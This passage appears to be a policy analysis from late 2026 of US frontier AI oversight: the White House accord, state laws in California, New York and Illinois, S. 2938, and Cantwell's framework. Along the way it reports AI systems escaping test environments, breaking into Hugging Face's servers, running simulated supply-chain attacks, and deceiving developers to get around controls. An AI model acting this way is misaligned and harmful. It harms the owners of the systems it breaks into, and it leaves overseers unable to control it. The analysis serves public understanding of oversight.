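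The task force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan noted that, according to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are running a working group on the accord.

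The accord originally had no deadlines. The task force and the six companies agreed on several at a meeting on December 3, and the White House published them on social media that evening. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

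The wording is also noncommittal, as the White House said the companies "will aim" to take these steps (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. Faisal also reported that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This may make it easier to agree on common standards, but the government will also be dealing with the companies as a bloc.

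### What an auditor could check in January

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their own deadline for setting minimum standards. This looks backwards, since an audit compares what a company does with what it is supposed to do. A financial auditor relies on accounting rules that existed before the audit began and that the client did not write.

It isn't as absurd as it looks. Finding an auditor, agreeing on access to confidential systems and signing a contract all take time, so a company that waited for finished standards might not see an audit start until spring. There are also some things an auditor could usefully examine in January:

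- **The company's existing promises.** An auditor could check whether staff follow the company's published frontier AI framework.
- **Past incidents.** An auditor could take a known case of a model escaping a test environment and ask when the company noticed, who found out, and whether the same thing could happen again.
- **The design of the new controls.** An auditor could read the December roadmap and look for obvious gaps.
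- **General standards.** NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describe how an organisation should manage AI risk. They could show whether a company has a sensible process, but not how much dangerous capability is too much.

The incident review is probably the most valuable of these, because it tests controls against a real event. It also needs no agreed standard, since everyone accepts that a model should not break into someone else's server.

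An auditor could not credibly report in January that the new controls work, because a control introduced on January 31 would have no record to examine. Computer security auditors report separately on whether controls are well designed at a given date and whether they operated properly over a period, often six months or more. Unless a company already had strong controls in place, the first meaningful finding about how the controls perform would therefore come in the second half of 2027.

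Early hiring also creates a risk that companies will ask their new auditors to help write the standards, since few other people know the subject. The auditors would then be checking their own work. American securities rules forbid this for the auditors of listed companies' accounts, but the accord contains no similar rule.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It argued that the blueprint lists obligations without stating that some, such as third-party audits, depend on other steps being completed first. The accord has the same weakness. Its four commitments look as though companies could carry them out in parallel, but the outside audit is worth little until someone has decided what the controls must achieve.

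### What binds the signatories

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord is not legally binding, because it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino noted, and the government promised nothing in return that might make it a contract. But a public commitment can acquire legal force indirectly, in four possible ways.

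The FTC already uses deceptive-practices law to police companies' claims about AI safety. Its 2012 case against Google over tracking cookies is a useful precedent for the accord, because part of the complaint alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code. Google paid $22.5 million because it was already under an order from an earlier case. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception.

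A missed deadline would probably not be enough for a case, because failing to do something is different from lying about it, and a company that only said it would "aim" to act has not made a firm commitment. The law would apply much more clearly to a company that announced in January that an independent auditor had reviewed its controls when the auditor had not. The deadlines help because they push companies to make specific claims that can be checked. Ferguson's two roles complicate federal enforcement, since he would decide whether to bring a case and also helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines. State attorneys general have similar consumer laws and do not answer to the president.

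Under securities law, investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and Anthropic was preparing a share sale when it signed. Courts often dismiss vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, but they treat a false claim about a completed audit more severely. Companies going public face more legal risk, because the federal protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings.

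However, securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company can avoid that liability by disclosing its risks frankly. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. A company that added a warning that it might not meet the accord's goals would protect itself against many lawsuits without making its models any safer.

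Agencies could write the accord's terms into their procurement contracts, and a company that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. This is the easiest way to make the accord binding, because agencies could do much of it without Congress. But someone would first have to rewrite "operating as intended" as a term that a contracting officer could apply.

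**Export controls.** Any signatory thinking of ignoring the task force will remember what happened to Anthropic in June. Before the accord, the Center for American Progress argued that a programme is voluntary in name only if the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. But export law concerns foreign access to sensitive technology, and a late audit has no obvious bearing on that. To use export controls against a late signatory, officials would need a separate national security reason, which they might find more readily for a company they disliked.

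Of the four, deceptive-practices law has the clearest legal basis, while the threat of export controls probably influences companies' behavior most. Neither makes up for the missing standard. A company that hires a lenient auditor, describes the audit accurately and changes nothing would be safe from the FTC and from its shareholders.

### The case for a voluntary start

The main argument for the accord is speed. If the companies meet the deadlines, all six will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. Passing a statute and writing the rules under it would probably take much longer. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Trump compared the one-page document to a constitution.

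The accord may also help build an audit market. Very few organisations know how to audit a frontier developer, and firms have little reason to train auditors before clients want them. Six wealthy clients hiring at the same time would change that. Auditors would learn what access they need and which controls fail, and Congress could then base a law on methods already tried. The signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

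This is a good argument, and critics of the accord can accept it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The worry is how the audit market will develop, because a company chooses and pays its auditor and can switch the next year. An auditor who finds serious problems may therefore lose the client to one who does not. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings and many of the ratings were far too generous. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills in Congress, would have the government license the assessors.

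An accord can also make a law seem less urgent. Opponents in the Senate blocked an AI safety bill on the day of the signing, though they may well have done so without the accord. If the audits stay private, Congress will learn much less from the trial period than supporters of a voluntary start assume. The companies could largely answer this objection, without breaching the accord, by publicly naming their auditors, disclosing what the auditors were allowed to see, and publishing a summary of the findings.

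## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have already passed laws requiring some of what the accord leaves to the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December and a heavily amended final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched leading companies' existing practices had become law.

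### Who is covered and what they owe

The three laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. All three use the 10^26-operation threshold for frontier models and count any later fine-tuning towards it. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

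Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies this covers. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is probably an undercount, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can check who falls under them.

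Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards applied at those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using models inside the company. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers, even though smaller ones must also report incidents.

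| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; in force January 1, 2027 | Signed; in force January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
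| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Company disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years | Every year |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. These are small, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large. None of the three laws lets officials block a release. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision.

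Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. This is the closest the laws come to continuous monitoring, and it covers models that developers may never release. But it only requires developers to report the assessments they make, and their own frameworks largely determine how often they make them.

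The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, no injury was reported, so probably only the deception category could apply. The law is meant to give early warning, but it could miss a prominent incident like this one.

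### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

None of the three laws contains a test or a passing score. They require developers to write, publish and follow their own rules. California's act, as copied in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with the same maximum penalty as failing to report an incident.

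Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices with a dangerous laboratory task that 10% of novices can complete unaided. Company A's framework requires extra safeguards once a model raises that figure to 20%, while Company B's framework sets the threshold at 40%. If both build models that raise it to 25%, Company A must add the safeguards before release, but Company B can release its model without them. Both comply with the law if they follow their own frameworks, so the attorney general could sue Company A for skipping the safeguards but not Company B.

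This does make testing enforceable. A company that quietly drops a promised biology test to meet a deadline now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. The law also sets no score that could go out of date.

A company that promises more takes on more legal risk. A careful lawyer might advise replacing "we will run this test before every release" with "we will conduct appropriate testing", which is much harder to break. New York's requirement that the framework describe the company's approach "in detail" may limit such vagueness a little. A company can also change its threshold without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

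The quality of the frameworks therefore matters, because making a company follow a weak one is only a modest gain. SaferAI, a nonprofit cited by CSIS, rated companies that had published safety frameworks and judged risk management weak or very weak at all of them. The best company scored 34%.

### What the Illinois auditor must decide

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but dropped them. The New York proposal met fierce opposition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section containing the framework and transparency duties. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior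 staff responsible for them have real authority.

The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. At Company B, an auditor would check that the company ran its test, compared the result with its 40% threshold and published what the law requires. If it did, Company B would pass, even if the auditor thought 40% was reckless. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the act calls only for recommendations on how to comply better. The draft Great American AI Act would also have licensed assessors judge whether the framework is adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

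A compliance audit is still useful because outsiders cannot see whether staff ran the promised tests or a manager overruled the results. In Illinois, the company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, neither of which the White House accord requires.

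Illinois also partly addresses the risk that auditors will try to please their clients. The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license auditors. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI safety. The duty to hire an auditor starts in January 2028, so the accord's signatories should have a year's experience of outside audits by then if they meet their deadlines.

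### The first year in California

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to produce any evidence. The most direct test of its mechanism came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. The group argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

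This is an accusation, and the Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53. Still, an outside group could compare a company's promises with its publications and point to a possible violation of law, where a year earlier it could have pointed only to a broken promise. But a competitor that had never promised a loss-of-control assessment would not have faced the same complaint.

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers at the time.

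Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). States have used public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine, against polluters and opioid makers, so a victory on that ground would reveal little about SB 53. The case does show that a state can sue about four months after an incident, and that a developer's legal risk extends beyond SB 53's $1 million penalties.

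There is much less evidence on incident reporting. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public can report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first annual summary, due on January 1, 2027, will be anonymized, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out in CalMatters. Anonymity may encourage companies to report candidly, but it will also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company reported a publicly known incident.

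### The complaint about a patchwork

The usual objection to state laws is that companies will have to follow different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to an "emerging patchwork". The Trump administration shares this concern, and its order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. From January, a company could have to report one serious incident to three states, with two different deadlines. New York and Illinois will also each charge large developers a share of the cost of running their programmes.

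The three state laws agree on most of the important requirements. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. It suggested that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because other states moved towards its narrower disclosure rules after it passed. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard".

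The reply is mostly convincing for the laws as they stand. One framework can satisfy all three laws, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The audit is a real extra cost, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it. All three laws also provide for developers to meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

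The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger as a prediction. Michigan's bill would cover companies according to what they spend on computing, so it could reach a different set of developers. New York's new office can write its own rules, including extra reporting requirements. In May, a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) proposed that the office also set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. This would deal with the problem of Company A and Company B, at least in New York. But if several states did the same, the patchwork could extend to the safety criteria themselves, with developers facing several different minimums.

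A federal minimum would avoid this, but the House draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker presented his state's law as a response to federal inaction, saying before he signed it that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Capitol News Illinois reported.

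## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The bill would go further than Illinois's law. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them for testing by the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design America's nuclear weapons. The bill had been in a Senate committee for about nine months when Pritzker made his remark.

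### What developers would have to do

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needs. This may include the model's code, training data and weights, details of its design and training, and its "interface engine" (probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a model).

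The weights matter most because a tester who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, study its internal workings, and ask it classified questions on a machine the developer cannot see. But the tester's copy of the weights could also be stolen, and the bill has no rules for storing it or destroying it afterwards.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deployment means making the system available outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights, so a company could use a model internally without triggering the ban. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis supporting the bill from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, called this a missed opportunity because the government might not learn what a model can do until the public has it.

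Under the Act, a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and its duty to answer requests does not depend on deployment. The Energy Secretary could therefore probably ask about a model used only in-house, but the company would not have to volunteer that the model existed. At a Senate hearing a year later, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research recommended required evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

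The bill also sets no schedule for retesting. The duty to take part has no end date, so the department could test a model again after an update, but it doesn't have to.

### Tests without a pass mark

The program would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, scheming (deceiving the people in charge), threats to critical infrastructure, and use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other adversary of the US government. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, which a laboratory test of an unreleased model could hardly measure. Expert attackers would try to jailbreak each system, and outside assessors would take part where feasible.

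Some of these definitions are very broad. The bill's definition of loss of control covers a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a chatbot that swears when its operator has forbidden it would count. The department would have to separate trivial lapses from dangerous ones, and the bill contains no scale for doing so.

The bill sets no criteria for passing the tests either, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would keep a model off the market until the model met required safety criteria. The ban on deployment depends on whether the company has cooperated, so a model cannot be barred because of its test results.

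If S. 2938 had been in force and the Energy Department, rather than AISI, had discovered GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, the department would have given OpenAI a formal report identifying the risk and recommending ways to contain it. OpenAI could still have released the model. To stop the release, officials would have needed another power, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic. The MONITOR Act, by contrast, would require approval before release.

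The bill could delay a launch in one way. It does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests, so a Secretary could argue that a company that releases its model halfway through testing is no longer participating. A court might well want clearer wording before accepting an open-ended delay, but a cautious developer would probably wait for the tests to finish.

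Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it combines compulsory disclosure with a penalty, and predicted that active regulation would follow. The prediction is reasonable, since the bill itself asks for a plan. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, drawing on the test results. The plan must:

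- recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures;
- outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing;
- suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need;
- assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight or approach superintelligence, and set out options for responding.

The Secretary would update the plan every year until the program expired after seven years. The program would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arrive.

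The first plan would rest on little evidence. If the program took its full 90 days to start, it would have nine months to test models and draw conclusions. By comparison, Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025 and published their first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later, FedScoop reported. So the Energy Department would have to begin mostly with existing tests.

The public might not learn much from the results. The bill calls for classified testing, with reports to the developers and a plan for Congress, although Hawley's office promised "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency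 or cover every frontier company, and S. 2938 would fix only the gap in coverage.

### The penalty and the gain from an early release

A company that refused to take part, or deployed a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. California caps the fine for an entire violation at $1 million.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. It releases a new model 30 days before it starts cooperating with the program, and the model raises its revenue by 10% during those 30 days. Half of the extra revenue is profit. The table compares this developer with a developer one-hundredth its size, under the same assumptions.

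| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $100 million | $1 million |
| Minimum fine as a share of revenue | 1% | 100% |
| Extra revenue from 30 days' early release | $300 million | $3 million |
| Profit on that revenue | $150 million | $1.5 million |
| Minimum fine for 30 days | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net result | Gain of $120 million | Loss of $28.5 million |

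The large developer gains more than it pays in fines if the new model raises its revenue by more than 2%. A court might treat the refusal to participate and the deployment as separate violations, which would double the fine to $60 million, but the early release would still be profitable. The fine would have to reach $5 million a day to cancel the gain. The bill allows a fine that high, because $1 million is the minimum, but it gives no guidance on when to charge more.

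These figures could be too high or too low. Customers who would have bought the company's older model anyway add nothing to the gain, while customers won from a rival may stay for years. More importantly, cooperating might not mean a month's delay, because the company could hand over its materials and launch the next day unless the department insisted on finishing its tests.

The fine therefore matters most for a company that wants to withhold material from the government. Its training data could become evidence in a copyright case, for example, or it may not trust the government with its weights. The large developer in the table could refuse indefinitely for $365 million a year, or 1% of its revenue. Few companies would treat the fine simply as a fee, because openly breaking a federal law would hurt their chances of winning government contracts, among other consequences. But a small company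 that substantially modified someone else's open-weight model could owe the same $1 million a day as the model's original developer. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would deter large developers better and be less likely to ruin small ones.

### Computing power as the trigger

A computing threshold has advantages over one based on ability. A developer can estimate the computation before a training run starts, and so know whether the law will apply. A threshold based on ability, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, is circular because someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. A model also cannot fall below a computing threshold by deliberately doing badly on a test.

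Computing power is a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Developers could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and fewer than 10^24 by the time the program expired. The threshold would miss all of those later models. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier, which the department would spend time testing.

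Developers have also moved much of their computing to the stages after initial training. Some goes to further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts at tasks. This probably counts towards the bill's threshold, although S. 2938, unlike the three state laws, does not explicitly address later fine-tuning. Computation used to run a finished model does not count. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt even if its users applied ten times as much computation to longer reasoning or to running many copies at once. AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when given more computation, which suggests that this is a serious gap.

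Distillation is another problem. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability at far lower cost. The bill does not specify whether the large model's training counts towards the small one's total.

The sponsors evidently anticipated some of this. The Secretary's plan must propose ways to keep up with "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", and the Secretary may propose a new definition of a covered system at any time, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law. This protects developers from a Secretary who wants to regulate too broadly, but it means the threshold could be badly out of date for years.

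Computing power works best as a first filter, with the regulator able to add smaller models that show dangerous abilities and drop large ones that don't. Revenue and spending thresholds, as in the FRONTIER Act, would help catch efficient models from big companies but could miss a small laboratory with a breakthrough.

### Energy or Commerce as the tester

The strongest reason to choose the Energy Department is its expertise in nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb, a tester has to know the right answer, which is secret. The department's laboratories employ people who know it and have classified facilities for running the test. They also operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department.

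That agreement already divided the work between the two departments. Energy leads evaluations of nuclear and radiological threats and can run classified tests for chemical and biological threats. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations on other subjects, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and negotiates access with companies for both departments. The agreement runs for five years unless a department withdraws, but it is not legally binding.

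S. 2938 would put the Energy Department in charge of testing for the whole range of risks. The department's advantage is much smaller outside nuclear weapons, since knowing how a warhead works does not help anyone tell whether an AI agent is deceiving its operator. CAISI has already completed dozens of evaluations and has agreements with five large developers. According to NIST, it also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who give feedback on its testing. Compulsory access would make good relations with developers less important, but they would still help. A resentful developer might not mention, for instance, that its model needs a particular prompt to perform at its best.

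Funding is a weakness of both choices. CAISI has only $10 million a year, while S. 2938 would give the Energy Department a large new task without new funding. The department's laboratories have far more resources than CAISI, but testing would compete with their other work.

The Energy Department also uses the technology it would test. Its undersecretary for science, Darío Gil, said it was already deploying AI agents across the laboratories, according to Dille (2026) in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer to help the three nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*. This gives the department useful experience of running frontier models on its own machines, but officials who rely on a model for weapons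 research may be reluctant to report that it is unsafe.

The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the Energy Department's predecessors, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. CAISI has a milder version of this conflict because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

Classified nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, which are safer places to store a model's weights than an ordinary office system. However, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warned that much of the related research takes place on less protected machines. A spy who broke in to steal an AI company's secrets could also obtain information about nuclear work, and the government might mistake commercial theft for an attempt to spy on its nuclear systems.

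It would probably be better to keep the 2024 division of labor and add the bill's compulsory access. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks and run the most secret tests, while CAISI would get more money and lead testing for cyberattack and loss-of-control risks.

### The push for a vote

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day the bill was introduced. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but the AI industry's opposition could still stop it. In June the bill-tracking site LegisLetter (*S. 2938*) still listed the original referral as the latest action.

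The sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, tried again in September, after AI agents had hacked outside systems and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of existential risks. They asked congressional leaders for a vote in a letter that said, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

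Blumenthal urged senators to support the bill at a hearing on September 30, the day after the White House accord. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, used it to promote a separate bill he was planning, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Roll Call reported that most of the other Republicans there worried more about falling behind China.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If S. 2938 has not become law by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

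## Public standards and continuous testing: from the Young bill to Cantwell's framework

S. 2938 would make testing compulsory, but it doesn't define what a model must do to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal scientists to set that standard. In February 2026 she co-sponsored a bill that would keep testing standards voluntary, but by October she wanted to keep frontier models off the market until an independent auditor had confirmed that they met federal standards.

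### The Young bill

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952; U.S. Senate, 2026) on February 26 with Cantwell and two other senators. Like Obernolte's House bill, it would write CAISI into law, so a future Commerce Secretary could not simply close the office. CAISI's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The bill would also create test facilities with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026).

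CAISI would assess models using public information or whatever companies chose to provide. NIST would contribute to voluntary technical standards for testing and consult a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups at least quarterly. The bill states that it gives NIST's director no new enforcement power.

Its confidentiality rule would let a company label anything it handed over as confidential, and then only the company and CAISI could see it. Read literally, the rule could stop CAISI from sharing an unreleased model with the Energy Department's nuclear specialists, who are best able to judge its answers about weapons. NIST could publish information drawn from confidential material only in aggregate, without identifying the companies.

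The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act*, which concerned an earlier version of the bill, objects that if companies are free to ignore best practices, some will cut corners to reach the market first. This is fair, but voluntary standards still have some value. American courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have done, and a NIST standard could be evidence of that after an accident. The bill would also have CAISI catalogue the metrics that industry and academia use and check whether they work, which has to happen before any standard can sensibly become compulsory.

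### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell published her six-point framework on October 7, eight days after the White House accord. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described it as an evolution of her earlier work at a time when safety concerns had grown sharply. She had told a hearing that the national laboratories and government experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security must lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

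The framework covers frontier models, children's use of AI, support for workers and international cooperation. Its central proposal is for NIST to write "clear, transparent, measurable" standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape test environments. NIST would also write specialized standards for open-source models.

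| | S. 3952 (Young) | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo testing | Nobody | "Covered" frontier models, which a bill would have to define |
| Criteria | Voluntary technical standards | Enforceable federal standards from NIST |
| How often | No schedule | "Continuous" |
| Who tests | CAISI, with companies' cooperation | Government and independent experts, plus independent auditors |
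| What follows a failure | Nothing | No release until the model passes an audit; penalties undecided |

A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that judging whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon may need national security expertise, while outside testers may know more about agents that deceive their operators. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report serious incidents.

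The framework has no legislative text and does not specify how it would be enforced. The aide said the mechanism would emerge in discussions and could include civil or criminal penalties. The auditor's position may matter more than the size of any fine. If a model cannot go on sale without a favorable audit, the auditor is in effect a licensing officer, and a bill would have to settle who appoints the auditor and whether a company can appeal. The bill would also need a rule for a model that passes in March and fails in September, when thousands of businesses may depend on it.

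Critics on the right want a federal standard to replace state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry but must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". None of Cantwell's six principles mentions preemption. Londono's argument is strongest once a federal standard exists, because fifty different pass marks would be worse than one. Before then, preemption would remove the state duties without replacing them. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's June blueprint for specifying preemption in far more detail than measurement methods or thresholds.

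### What a public criterion has to specify

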